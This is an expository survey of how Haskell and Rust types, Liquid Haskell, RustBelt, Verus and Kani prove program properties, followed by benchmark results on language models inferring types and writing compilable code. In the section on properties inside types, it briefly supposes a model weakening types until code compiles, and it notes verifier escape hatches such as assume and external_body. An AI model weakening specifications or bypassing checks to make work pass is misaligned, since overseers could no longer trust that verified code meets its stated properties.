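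Such values weaken the free theorems too. Haskell is lazy, meaning it computes a value only when needed. Suppose r ignores its input and returns a list with `undefined` as its only element, and f ignores its argument and returns 7. Then map f (r xs) is [7], but r (map f xs) contains `undefined`. Wadler shows that in a language with unrestricted recursion, the theorem covers only strict functions f, which fail whenever their argument does.

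A verifier can also reach absurd conclusions about a program that never returns. In an exercise in UCSD ProgSys' *Elemental Measures*, Liquid Haskell accepts a merge sort whose stated type allows only empty output. The bug is in how the function handles one-element lists. It splits [5] into [] and [5], then calls itself on [5] again, forever. When Liquid Haskell checks a recursive function, it assumes that the recursive calls satisfy the stated type. Here it assumes that both calls return empty lists, and merging those gives an empty list, so the function passes. A termination check would reject the program because the list doesn't get shorter.

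In most languages a false claim about a call that never returns is harmless, because the code after the call never runs. Vazou and colleagues found that laziness removes this protection. They describe a function `foo` that takes a number n ≥ 0 and has a declared result of at least 0 and smaller than n. For positive n it returns n − 1, and for 0 it calls itself forever. The program passes `foo 0` to another function, which ignores it and divides 2014 by 0. A standard checker infers that `foo 0` is at least 0 and less than 0. No number is both, so the checker treats the division as unreachable and accepts the program. Haskell never computes `foo 0`, so it reaches the division and crashes.

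Vazou and colleagues therefore made Liquid Haskell prove termination as well, mainly by checking that some measure of size shrinks with each recursive call. They applied the tool to more than 10,000 lines of Haskell libraries, and found and fixed a subtle bug in the `text` library's Unicode handling.

### Unchecked laws and escape hatches

A sorting function also relies on `Ord` describing a sensible order. The compiler checks that a programmer has supplied comparisons of the right type, but not that they are consistent. If someone defines `x <= y` as true for every pair, insertion sort returns every list unchanged, because every list is in ascending order by that definition.

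Many Haskell type classes have laws of this kind, and programmers usually argue for them on paper. In *Total Haskell is Reasonable Coq*, Spector-Zabusky, Breitner and colleagues describe a small library whose laws are justified in an 80-line comment, and a data type in GHC's source code whose two invariants were stated only in comments. Their tool, hs-to-coq, translates such code into Coq, where people can prove the laws.

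Haskell's best-known escape hatch is `unsafeCoerce`, which has the type `a -> b` and makes the compiler treat a value of one type as a value of any other. Liquid Haskell's `assume` keyword makes the tool accept a function's refinement type without checking it. Domínguez and Spiwack (2025), in *Refinement-Types Driven Development*, use `assume` for a function that picks an unused variable name, because Liquid Haskell cannot reason well enough about the underlying library function. They recommend justifying every such assumption in writing, since a wrong assumption can make the tool accept faulty programs. Both escape hatches appear in the source code, so a reviewer can search for them.

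### Why precise types are harder to write

The Damas–Milner algorithm, often called Hindley–Milner inference, finds the most general type of an expression in Haskell's core language without annotations. The TF-Bench benchmark measures how well language models do the same task. More precise types often need features outside that core, and the programmer then has to supply some of the type information.

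One such feature is the higher-rank type, in which an argument must itself be polymorphic. Take a function that applies f to both halves of a pair:

```haskell
both f (x, y) = (f x, f y)
```

Inference gives it the type `(a -> b) -> (a, a) -> (b, b)`, so both halves must have the same type. Reversing a list of numbers and a list of names in one call would be perfectly safe, but the programmer has to write the type that allows it:

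```haskell
both :: (forall a. [a] -> [a]) -> ([b], [c]) -> ([b], [c])
```

J. B. Wells proved in 1994 that no algorithm can infer types in general for System F, the polymorphic calculus in which `forall` may appear anywhere in a type.

With GADTs, a function may have no most general type. Suppose `Expr` has a constructor `Number :: Int -> Expr Int`, and consider this definition:

```haskell
value (Number n) = n
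```

Both `Expr a -> a` and `Expr a -> Int` are valid types for `value`, because matching on `Number` shows that `a` is `Int`. Neither is a special case of the other, so the programmer must choose. If someone later adds a constructor for text, only the first type lets `value` return text as well.

Polymorphic recursion, in which a function calls itself at a different type, also needs a signature:

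```haskell
data Nested a = Flat a | Nest (Nested [a])

depth :: Nested a -> Int
depth (Flat _) = 0
depth (Nest n) = 1 + depth n
```

The inner call to `depth` receives a `Nested [a]`. Without the signature, the algorithm assumes that `depth` has a single type throughout its own body. It would then have to make `a` equal to `[a]`, which is impossible, so it rejects the function.

Type families, which are functions that the compiler evaluates on types, can leave a type ambiguous. Lindley and McBride use one to add lengths, so that joining vectors of lengths m and n gives a vector of length m + n. Their function `vtake` takes a number m and a vector of length m + n, and returns the first m elements. GHC rejected the obvious definition because it could not infer n from m + n in the recursive call, as it had no rule that different values of n always give different sums. The error message was about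 twenty lines long and pointed to the recursive call, but the solution was to change the function's signature. Lindley and McBride added a parameter that carries no data and only specifies n, and every caller has to supply it.

Errors can appear far from their cause even in simple code. Suppose a programmer writes a helper for numbering items and forgets to convert the number to text:

```haskell
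label n = "item " ++ n
```

The compiler infers `String -> String` and accepts the definition. It then reports an error wherever another function passes `label` a number, although the programmer intended those calls. With the signature `label :: Int -> String`, the compiler reports the error in the definition instead. Without the signature, a coding agent that edits the lines named in the error messages would change correct code.

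### Properties inside types or beside them

The more precise a type is, the more facts the compiler needs to check code that uses it. Lindley and McBride built a text editor out of boxes whose types include their width and height. When the program places two boxes side by side, the height of the result is the larger of the two heights. GHC couldn't derive this from a comparison of the heights, so they first wrote three lemmas. They later built the missing equations into the type that the comparison returns, which meant changing that type whenever a new function needed another fact. They also tried a more exact type for cropping a box, but this required reasoning about how subtraction, addition and minimum interact, and they went back to a less exact one. A person or model designing such types has to foresee what other functions in the program will need. A model that is free to edit the types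 can also weaken them until the code compiles.

Refinement types avoid some of this work. Domínguez and Spiwack compare the two approaches on a common problem in compilers, replacing a variable without changing the meaning of other variables. For example, if we carelessly replace y with x in a function that takes x and returns y, we get a function that returns its own input. An earlier library, the foil, guards against this with ingenious type-level names for sets of variables. In Liquid Haskell, ordinary sets in the substitution function's signature were enough, and its code did not change.

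Liquid Haskell still accepted a version that skipped the renaming step and made this mistake. The function's signature described which variables may occur in the result but omitted the rule for what the program must do each time it meets a new variable. Domínguez and Spiwack enforced that rule with an abstract type whose only operation for adding a variable also checks the name and changes it if necessary. They recommend using whichever mechanism is simpler for each property and say the technology is not yet ready for everyday programming.

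Programmers can also keep the types simple and prove properties as separate theorems, an approach Liquid Haskell also supports. According to *Functional Pearl* (2018), it automatically proves "lightweight" properties, such as that the length of a list is never negative, but users must supply proofs of harder ones. In *A Cost-Aware Probability Monad for Liquid Haskell* (2026), a refinement type describes the elements of a randomly shuffled list, but a separate theorem states that all orders are equally likely. In Erkok's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.TP.InsertionSort*, the sorting function's type doesn't specify order, and the correctness proof is separate. Erkok could choose a definition of "permutation" that suited the proof, and people who only call the function don't have to deal with it.

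Types are useful to programmers who work with language models because the compiler checks them on every build. In *AI Haskell Generation*, a discussion on the Haskell community forum, one programmer recommends generating the types and core function signatures first, then letting the model fill in the rest. The types give the model "anchor points", and the compiler ensures that the parts match. Another participant objects that writing a formal specification only moves the problem, because someone still has to turn an intention in ordinary language into a precise statement.

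The two approaches also differ when somebody adds a function. If the type of a search tree includes the ordering, the checker rejects the faulty `negateKeys`. If the ordering appears only in theorems about insertion and lookup, those theorems remain true, `negateKeys` compiles, and the fault goes unnoticed until somebody tries to prove that the function preserves the ordering.

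## What Rust's types prove and what needs a separate verifier

A Rust version of the faulty `negateKeys` would also compile, because Rust's types don't describe the order of keys in a tree either. Unlike ordinary Haskell types, they do record which code may use or change a piece of memory at each point in the program.

### Ownership, borrowing and lifetimes

A C programmer frees memory by hand and may free some that another part of the program still uses, a bug called use after free. Java and Haskell avoid this with a garbage collector, which looks for unused memory while the program runs. Rust has no garbage collector and prevents use after free with ownership rules, as Red Hat Research Quarterly explains. Every value has one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value. Passing a value to a function normally transfers ownership to the function,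 and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable.

Code can also borrow a value through a reference. A shared reference, `&T`, allows reading, and an exclusive reference, `&mut T`, also allows changes. At any moment a value can have several shared references or one exclusive reference, but not both. The part of the compiler that enforces this is the borrow checker. It rejects the following code:

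```rust
let mut names = vec![String::from("Ada")];
let first = &names[0];
names.push(String::from("Bo"));
println!("{first}");
```

A vector keeps its elements in one block of memory. When the block is full, `push` moves the elements to a larger block and frees the old one, so `first` could point to freed memory. The compiler rejects the program because `push` needs an exclusive reference while the shared reference `first` is still in use. Without the last line, the program compiles.

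A lifetime is the part of the program during which a reference must stay valid. Function signatures can relate the lifetimes of several references:

```rust
fn longer<'a>(x: &'a str, y: &'a str) -> &'a str
```

Here `'a` is a lifetime variable, and the signature allows callers to use the result only while both inputs are still valid. The compiler checks the body of `longer` against this signature once, then checks each caller against the signature alone. Rust can establish memory safety, a global property, through these local checks because each signature contains everything about a function that the compiler needs to check its callers. Including this information makes the type schema larger, since a struct that holds a reference needs a lifetime parameter, and structs that contain that struct usually need one too.

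Two traits extend the rules to threads. `Send` marks types whose values can move to another thread, and `Sync` marks types that several threads can share by reference. `Rc`, a pointer with several owners, counts its owners with ordinary addition. If two threads added to the count at once, one addition could be lost and the program might free the value too early. `Rc` is therefore not `Send`, and the function that starts a thread accepts only code whose captured values are all `Send`. `Arc` is slower but counts safely across threads. The compiler infers both traits for a new type from its fields, so an `Rc` deep inside a struct can cause an error in a distant file that starts a thread.

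In safe code, these rules prevent use after free, data races and changes to a value through one reference while other code reads it through another. A few types, such as `Cell` and `Mutex`, allow changes through a shared reference under restrictions. Threads cannot share a `Cell`, and each thread must acquire a `Mutex`'s lock before accessing the value inside.

### RustBelt and its condition on unsafe code

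Rust guarantees that safe code, meaning code without the keyword `unsafe`, cannot cause undefined behavior. Undefined behavior is an operation, such as reading freed memory, after which the language guarantees nothing about the program. Some code, including the code inside `Vec` that manages raw memory, needs operations that safe code doesn't allow. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) explains that an `unsafe` block permits five more operations, such as following a raw pointer, and that all the usual checks still apply to the rest of the code in the block. The programmer is responsible for using those five operations correctly.

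RustBelt (Jung, Jourdan, Krebbers and Dreyer, 2018) is a proof in Coq that this arrangement can work. The usual way to prove a type system safe is to show that a well-typed program can always take its next step and is still well-typed afterwards. *Modular Formal Verification of Rust Programs with Unsafe Blocks* (2022) explains that this method fails here because unsafe code does not follow the typing rules. RustBelt instead gives each type a meaning in logic, which states what memory a value of that type owns and what other code may do with that memory. Jung and colleagues proved that every typing rule for safe code respects these meanings. For each library that uses unsafe code internally, someone must also prove that the implementation fits the meaning of its public types. If all the libraries in a program meet this condition, the program is free of undefined behavior, however the safe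 code combines them.

Jung and colleagues carried out such proofs for several standard types. In the process they found that a type belonging to `Mutex` was `Sync` in cases where it should not have been, which allowed a data race in safe code.

A library can break the condition even if its `unsafe` blocks contain no mistakes. `Vec` stores a length and a capacity, and its unsafe code assumes that the length never exceeds the capacity. A method in the same module could set the length too high using only safe operations, and a later read would then go beyond the allocated memory. Xu (2025) concludes in *A Trace-based Approach for Code Safety Analysis* that one cannot judge such a function in isolation. Like the search tree, `Vec` has an invariant that every method in its module must preserve, and memory safety depends on it.

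RustBelt is also about a formal model of Rust, and the real compiler has bugs of its own. In October 2026 a GitHub user reported one, *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*. Owen (2026) writes in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* that safe code could use the bug to read freed memory, but only if someone wrote the code for that purpose. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that Anthropic then asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is type-safe. Claude found dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads freed memory. The attempted proof was useful because each place where it failed pointed to a possible bug.

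### What safe code can still get wrong

Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from properties specific to one program. Rust's compiler enforces some of the universal ones, such as memory safety. Safe Rust programs can still fail in these ways:

- They can panic, which means stop with an error, for example when code reads the tenth element of a list of nine.
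- Arithmetic can overflow when a result is too large for its type.
- Two threads can deadlock, each holding a lock that the other needs.
- Memory can leak. Two `Rc` values that refer to each other keep each other's count above zero, so the program never frees them.
- The answer can simply be wrong. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, gives the example of an admin page that forgets to check whether the visitor is an admin.

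Freedom from data races does not make concurrent code correct either. Suppose an account holds 100 and two threads each try to withdraw 80. Each locks the account, reads 100, releases the lock, checks that 100 is enough, then locks the account again and subtracts 80. Every access happened under a lock, but the balance is now −60.

### A midpoint that overflows

Suppose a server keeps the times of past events in ascending order in a vector called `times`, and needs to find the first event at or after time t. A binary search halves the range of possible positions on each pass. The positions have type `u32`, which holds whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295.

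```rust
while lo < hi {
    let mid = (lo + hi) / 2;
    if times[mid as usize] < t { lo = mid + 1; } else { hi = mid; }
}
```

If `lo` is 3,000,000,000 and `hi` is 4,000,000,000, their sum is 7,000,000,000, which does not fit in a `u32`. A debug build panics here. A release build with default settings subtracts 2^32 and continues with 2,705,032,704, so the midpoint is 1,352,516,352, far below `lo`.

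If the right answer is position 3,500,000,000, the release build never finishes. Half of a `u32` is at most 2,147,483,647, so every midpoint falls before the answer. The code keeps setting `lo` to at most 2^31 and never changes `hi`.

The borrow checker accepts the function because the function handles memory correctly, and tests on vectors of ordinary size pass. A test can reveal the fault only if the vector has more than 2.1 billion entries, which take up about 17 GB.

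The usual correction is `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`, which gives 3,500,000,000 for the same values. It can't overflow if `lo` is at most `hi`, because the result then never exceeds `hi`.

### The corrected search in Verus

Verus lets the programmer write the specification and the invariant next to the Rust code:

```rust
spec fn sorted(s: Seq<u64>) -> bool {
    forall|i: int, j: int| 0 <= i <= j < s.len() ==> s[i] <= s[j]
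}

fn first_since(times: &Vec<u64>, t: u64, start: u32, end: u32) -> (r: u32)
    requires
        sorted(times@),
        start <= end < times.len(),
        t <= times@[end as int],
    ensures
        start <= r <= end,
        t <= times@[r as int],
        forall|i: int| start <= i < r ==> times@[i] < t,
{
    let mut lo = start;
    let mut hi = end;
    while lo < hi
        invariant
            sorted(times@),
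            start <= lo <= hi <= end < times.len(),
            t <= times@[hi as int],
            forall|i: int| start <= i < lo ==> times@[i] < t,
        decreases hi - lo,
    {
        let mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
        assert(lo <= mid < hi);
        if times[mid as usize] < t { lo = mid + 1; } else { hi = mid; }
    }
    lo
}
```

`requires` introduces the precondition. The vector must be sorted, `end` must be a valid position, and the event at `end` must not be earlier than t, so that an answer exists. `ensures` introduces the postcondition. Event r must be at or after t, and all events from `start` up to but not including r must be earlier than t.

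The function `sorted` and the `assert` are ghost code, which exists only for the proof. The `assert` is a hint that Verus must prove before using it. `times@` stands for the vector's contents as a mathematical sequence, and `int` is the type of whole numbers of any size, so arithmetic in the specification never overflows.

The invariant leads to the same three obligations as in Hoare's division program:

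- It must be true at the start. There `lo` is `start` and `hi` is `end`, so the precondition supplies the first three lines. The fourth is about positions from `start` up to but not including `start`, and there are none.
- Each pass must preserve it. If the event at `mid` is earlier than t, then so are all events before it, because the vector is sorted, and `lo` can move to `mid + 1`. Otherwise the event at `mid` is at or after t, and `hi` can move to `mid`. In both cases `lo` stays at or below `hi`, because `mid` is smaller than `hi`.
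- It must be strong enough at the end. When the loop stops, `lo < hi` is false, and the invariant says that `lo` is at most `hi`, so they are equal. The last two lines of the invariant then give the last two lines of the postcondition.

By default Verus checks the loop body using only what the invariant contains. If the programmer leaves `sorted(times@)` out of the invariant, the proof fails, even though the precondition already includes it and the loop never changes the vector.

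The `decreases` line is used to prove termination. It names a quantity, here `hi - lo`, that must get smaller on every pass and can never be negative. If someone writes `lo = mid` in place of `lo = mid + 1`, the invariant still holds after every pass, and only the termination obligation fails. For example, when `lo` is 7 and `hi` is 8, `mid` is 7, so `lo = mid` leaves `hi - lo` unchanged.

Verus also requires a proof that arithmetic in the running code doesn't overflow and that every index is within bounds. With the old midpoint, the proof must show that `lo + hi` is at most 4,294,967,295, but this doesn't follow from the invariant, so Verus rejects the code. The programmer can correct the formula or add the precondition that `end` is at most 2,147,483,647, which every verified caller must then prove. Ordinary Rust code can still call the function with an unsorted vector, since the program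 doesn't check preconditions when it runs.

*Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* (Crichton, 2026) describes a similar overflow in a bitset, which stores a set of small numbers as single bits in 64-bit words. The number of words needed for d numbers is d / 64, rounded up. The common formula `(d + 63) / 64` overflows when d is close to the largest possible value, so the Verus version needs a longer formula. Crichton wrote most of the specifications by hand and relied heavily on AI for the proofs.

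Verus supports only part of Rust, according to *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of verified Rust programs. For example, it could not handle the tasks that needed floating-point numbers. Programmers can also bypass its checks. `assume` and `admit` make Verus accept a property without proof, and `external_body` makes it trust a function without checking its body. *VeriContest* therefore ran Verus with a flag that forbids all three. Companies also use Verus on production code. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) reports that Amazon has verified key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine with it.

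### Why ownership makes proofs easier

The proof above doesn't have to show that `times` stays unchanged during the search, because Rust's shared reference already guarantees it. In C, another pointer could lead to the same memory, so the proof would need an explicit statement that no write in the loop, or in any function it calls, touches the array. Likewise, if a Rust function receives an exclusive reference to one vector, the verifier can assume that the call leaves every other vector unchanged. It can treat each vector as a mathematical sequence, and `push` as an operation that produces a longer one.

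Unsafe code lacks this convenience. The standard library's `LinkedList` consists of nodes connected by raw pointers, and the borrow checker doesn't track ownership of the memory they point to. Cook and colleagues describe a proof about `LinkedList` in VeriFast, a verifier that uses separation logic, a logic for reasoning about separate pieces of memory. The proof defines a property called `Nodes`, which requires the list to exclusively own each node between its first and last pointers. Every function must accept and return a list with this property. The proof covers 19 functions directly and implies that 5 more are safe, but people had to write by hand what the compiler provides for safe code.

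Exclusive ownership doesn't supply the program's own invariants. Crichton's bitset requires the unused bits in its last word to be zero, because otherwise the subset test could give the wrong answer. Verus can attach such an invariant to a type, but this feature did not work well with a method that changes the words through mutable references, so Crichton repeated the invariant in the precondition and postcondition of each method.

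### Translating Rust into Lean or Rocq

Programmers can also translate Rust code into the language of a proof assistant and prove theorems about the result. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes three tools for this. Aeneas translates safe Rust into Lean, and rocq-of-rust translates Rust into Rocq. The third tool, hax, supports Lean, Rocq and the proof language F*.

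Aeneas relies on ownership even more than Verus does. Because the borrow checker rules out hidden changes to memory, Aeneas can translate a Rust function into a mathematical one that takes and returns values. The result is `ok` with a value, `fail` for a panic or overflow, or `div` for a computation that never ends. A loop becomes a recursive function, and someone has to prove that it terminates. Runtime Verification's company blog post *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains that its proofs don't cover memory safety because Rust has already established it.

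Klaus and colleagues applied Aeneas and hax to cryptographic code. One function computes how far a protocol step may shrink its data, by taking the smallest of several limits. In February 2026 an AI prover called Aleph proved two theorems about this function, each stating that the result stays within one of the limits. Aleph found that the first proof did not need the assumption that keeps a subtraction in the code from going below zero. The theorem covers only calls that return a result, so a call that fails cannot contradict it. Four other theorems about the same function were still marked `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

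The AI provers did well on case distinctions and simple arithmetic, but they did not find loop invariants, and people still had to choose the specifications. Klaus and colleagues acknowledge that two completed theorems are a small sample, and AI provers have improved since.

Verifying translated code requires trusting the translator, and Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found differences between Rust's behavior and hax's output for certain patterns. Aeneas also can't translate generic functions with trait bounds, so Klaus and colleagues rewrote one for 64-bit numbers. They then proved that the new version matches its mathematical definition and that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows. They consider the two versions equivalent, but Lean has not checked that. The `LinkedList` proof also required small changes to the code, but a separate tool checks that the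 changed version preserves every behavior of the original.

The two approaches can be combined. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) uses a Rust verifier backed by Lean on problems with Verus specifications.

### The standard-library contest

Almost every Rust program depends on the standard library, which contains about 7,500 unsafe functions and 3,000 safe ones with unsafe code inside. RustBelt's condition applies to all of this code. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation launched a contest to verify the library, with prizes for specific challenges (Rust Foundation, *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, 2026). The contest aims to prove that the code has no undefined behavior, though some of the proofs go further and show that functions return the right answers.

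Contributors working by hand made slow progress, writing 725 proof harnesses in sixteen months for Kani, a model checker for Rust. A proof harness looks like a unit test, but it calls the function with symbols that stand for all possible inputs. Kani then examines every path through the code. Unless someone supplies a loop invariant, Kani unrolls each loop up to a fixed number of passes and reports a failure if the loop could run longer.

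Amazon's Kani team then built Autoharness, which generates harnesses automatically. Cook and colleagues report these results for the library's 33,955 functions, as of March 2026:

| Result of Autoharness | Functions |
|---|---|
| Skipped, mostly because the function is generic | 17,207 |
| Harness generated, but verification failed | 4,778 |
| Verified without a contract | 11,675 |
| Verified against a contract (a precondition and postcondition) | 295 |

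Most failures came from missing models, timeouts or unsupported features, so they don't show that the code is wrong. Some successes also mean more than others. The 10,194 verified functions that contain no unsafe code of their own are a clear gain, because Kani also checks the unsafe code they call. Another 622 are unsafe functions that passed with no precondition. Either they can't cause any of the errors Kani checks for, or they depend on something it doesn't check, such as the rules on overlapping references. Including those with handwritten harnesses, 989 functions have proofs against a contract.

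Kani does not detect data races, and nobody has solved the contest's two concurrency challenges, on `Arc` and the atomic types. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort* (2025), an independent account, reports that 9 of the 27 challenges had been solved as of October 2025 and concludes that the library was far from fully verified.

Language models played a small part in these figures. Autoharness is an ordinary compiler pass that applies fixed rules to each function. Cook and colleagues tried using a language model to write formal contracts from programmers' comments explaining why unsafe code is safe. They call this preliminary, and a person must review each contract. They were limited by specification, because a tool can generate a harness mechanically, but a precondition has to capture what the function's author relied on.

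The contest found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities in the library, only problems such as wrong safety comments and incorrect results from some vector instructions. Cook and colleagues took this as a sign that the existing tests work well. But in November 2026, Bae reported in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* that an AI-powered scanner at Microsoft had found several memory-safety bugs in the library, some of which safe code can trigger.

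Bae traces the bugs to unsafe code that wrongly assumes that other code won't panic, that the operating system behaves as expected, or that a user's implementation of a trait is correct. Rust, like Haskell, lets a user write an invalid ordering. In safe code, an invalid ordering leads at worst to a wrong answer, a panic or an endless loop, but unsafe code that relies on it may read the wrong memory. Library code that calls a user's trait implementation is usually generic, and Autoharness skipped 9,635 generic functions.

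## How well models infer types and write well-typed code

A language model that writes Haskell or Rust has to keep track of the type of everything it uses. Researchers test this by asking models for the type of a finished function, or by asking for whole programs and counting how many the compiler rejects.

### Type inference without familiar names

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, built TF-Bench from 188 functions in the Haskell Prelude, the library that every Haskell program imports by default. About 27% of the functions work on fixed types, 32% have type variables, and 41% involve type classes. For each function, the model receives the code and the types of all the functions that the code calls, and must reply with the function's type and nothing else. A task about `break`, which splits a list at the first element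 that meets a condition, could look like this:

```haskell
not  :: Bool -> Bool
(.)  :: (b -> c) -> (a -> b) -> a -> c
span :: (a -> Bool) -> [a] -> ([a], [a])

break p = span (not . p)
```

The answer is `(a -> Bool) -> [a] -> ([a], [a])`. Hindley–Milner inference derives it mechanically, using only the information in the task.

A model could also remember the type of `break` from its training data or guess it from the names. He and colleagues therefore made a second version of every task without meaningful names:

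```haskell
f1 :: T1 -> T1
f2 :: (t1 -> t2) -> (t3 -> t1) -> t3 -> t2
f3 :: (t3 -> T1) -> [t3] -> ([t3], [t3])

f4 f5 = f3 (f1 `f2` f5)
```

The logic is the same as before. `f2` passes the result of `f5` to `f1`, so `f5` must return a `T1`. The combined function also returns a `T1`, as `f3` requires, so the type of `f4` is `(t3 -> T1) -> [t3] -> ([t3], [t3])`. The names of the type variables in the answer don't matter, because `a -> b` and `c -> d` mean the same thing. A script checks the model's answer by putting it and the correct type into a small Haskell program that compiles only if the two are equivalent.

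| Model | Original names | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.42% | 55.85% |
| o3 | 81.91% | 52.66% |
| GPT-5 | 83.34% | 51.95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.70% | 51.60% |
| o3-mini | 90.43% | 48.40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.70% | 44.15% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 55.85% on the renamed tasks, the best of 64 models. The newest models He and colleagues tested date from August 2025, so the scores don't measure what models from late 2026 can do.

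The models tested relied heavily on names. In a test with three older models, replacing type names such as `Int` and `Ord` lowered scores the most, followed by replacing function names. Replacing type variables made much less difference, as one would expect, since the name `a` carries no information. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano all scored about 83% with the original names, but 52%, 48% and 41% respectively without them.

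Further training on code raised one Qwen2.5 model's score from 74% to 82% on the original tasks but lowered it from 36% to 32% on the renamed ones. Further training on mathematics raised a Qwen2 model's score on both, from 64% to 71% on the originals and from 22% to 34% on the renamed tasks. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering also helped more on the renamed tasks, where its score rose from 30% to 51%, than on the originals, where it rose from 78% to 84%.

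A coding agent rarely needs to infer a type this way, because GHC can do it. But a model writing a function has to reason similarly before GHC has a finished function to check. Typical mistakes in TF-Bench were overly general types, unnecessary class constraints and arguments in the wrong order, any of which can stop a larger program from compiling.

### Haskell compared with OCaml, Scala and Java

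*Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models write working programs in functional languages. Its framework, FPEval, uses 721 exercises from the programming website LeetCode (184 easy, 346 medium and 191 hard). The models attempted each exercise once per language, in Haskell, OCaml and Scala, with Java for comparison. They started from a template, which for Haskell and OCaml already included the function's type.

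| Model and result | Haskell | OCaml | Scala | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, passes all tests | 14.15% | 9.43% | 19.28% | 22.19% |
| GPT-3.5, does not compile | 25.52% | 43.14% | 14.01% | 10.40% |
| GPT-4o, passes all tests | 27.18% | 36.20% | 38.83% | 43.69% |
| GPT-4o, does not compile | 21.36% | 21.08% | 9.57% | 6.24% |
| GPT-5, passes all tests | 42.34% | 52.16% | 58.36% | 61.14% |
| GPT-5, does not compile | 24.28% | 13.73% | 9.27% | 4.62% |

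The remaining programs compiled but failed a test or ran out of time. GPT-5 could do better than its compile-error rates of 24.28% in Haskell and 4.62% in Java suggest, because Lang and colleagues switched off its reasoning to make the comparison with the older models fair.

Compile errors account for much of the gap between GPT-5's results in Java and Haskell. It passed 19 percentage points more exercises in Java, but among the programs that compiled, the gap was only 8 points (about 64% in Java and 56% in Haskell).

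Static typing alone can't explain the difference, since Java also checks types before a program runs. Lang and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less Haskell and OCaml, but they did not test this. This would fit the ranking of the languages, but not how their results changed over time. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the share of programs that didn't compile fell by two thirds in OCaml but hardly changed in Haskell, although both languages are rare in training data.

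Models carry over habits from more common languages. In one TypeScript exercise, a small model translating from Python called `split` without an argument, which Python allows and TypeScript does not. Lang and colleagues also found many programs written in an imperative style, which changes variables step by step as Java programs usually do. In Scala, the most common style problem was the use of `return`, which is normal in Java but discouraged in Scala. Such code often compiles, so these habits explain only some of the errors.

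### Borrow errors, trait errors and ordinary mistakes

In Rust, a line can be correct on its own and still conflict with a borrow many lines earlier. *AdaTrans* (2026), a paper on translating C into Rust, argues that models struggle with ownership because they predict each piece of code mainly from its local context, while ownership rules connect distant parts of a program.

But models also make many mistakes that have nothing to do with ownership. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected 86,726 faulty solutions to programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of the 52,669 that didn't compile, 23,416 were in Rust, nearly twice as many as in any other language. They attribute this to Rust's stricter compile-time checks. They also found that all the models made many basic mistakes, such as undeclared variables, missing imports and simple type mismatches.

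The study is limited as evidence about current practice because most of its seven models were small or old, with GPT-4.1-mini among the stronger ones. Contest solutions are also short, so they contain few of the long-distance constraints that a large project has.

Agents that work on existing Rust projects face more of those constraints. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) attributes 32.6% of the agents' compile errors to Rust's type and trait system. One agent repeatedly called a method on an object whose type did not satisfy the method's trait bounds. The other main source of errors was the repository's structure, for instance when an agent used a type without importing it.

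Both kinds of error depend on declarations elsewhere in the project, so distance probably matters in large programs. But neither study varied distance alone, as He and colleagues did with names. The evidence that models rely on names is therefore stronger than the evidence for the other two explanations, scarce training data and distant constraints.

### Rejecting a token that cannot fit

A model writes code in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a bracket. One way to prevent type errors is to check each token before adding it to the program. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, did this for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with static types. Suppose the model has written this much, where `text` is a string:

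```typescript
const num = Number(text);
return parseInt(num
```

Type-constrained decoding then works as follows:

1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the decoder draws one at random according to these probabilities.
2. A checker adds the token to the code so far and asks whether any continuation would turn the result into a well-typed program.
3. If there is one, the decoder keeps the token and moves on. If not, it sets the token's probability to zero and draws again.

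In this example, CodeLlama 34B would have continued with `, 10)`. The type checker rejects this because `parseInt` expects a string as its first argument and `num` is a number, so nothing written after `, 10)` can make the call well-typed. The checker accepts `.toString()`, which converts the number to a string.

An ordinary compiler can't do this check because it needs a complete program. The checker shouldn't reject `num` as soon as it appears, since `num` can still become part of a longer expression of the right type. Instead, it searches through types, starting from "number" and following the properties and function calls available on numbers to look for a path that ends at "string".

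Mündler and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two sets of short exercises. On average, 94% of the compile errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors, so checking syntax alone would have prevented few of them. When the models wrote new functions, type constraints reduced compile errors by 75% on one set and 56% on the other.

The number of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% on average, because most programs had compiled without help. On one of the sets, 17 of the 636 programs written by the strongest model, Qwen2.5 32B, didn't compile. The constraints reduced this to 2, and the share of correct programs rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. When models were asked to repair programs that didn't compile, the number of correct results rose by 37%.

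Some errors remained because models sometimes ran out of time producing a long chain of pointless method calls after the checker rejected their preferred token. The checks also made generation about 40% to 50% slower.

### When the checker rejects valid programs

The TypeScript checker covers only part of the language. Mündler and colleagues therefore kept every program that compiled without constraints and used the checker only to replace those that didn't. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on the same six models but appears to have constrained every program. In almost every setting, the models wrote more correct programs without constraints. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen2.5 32B passed 82.3% of one set of exercises without constraints and 72.3% with them.

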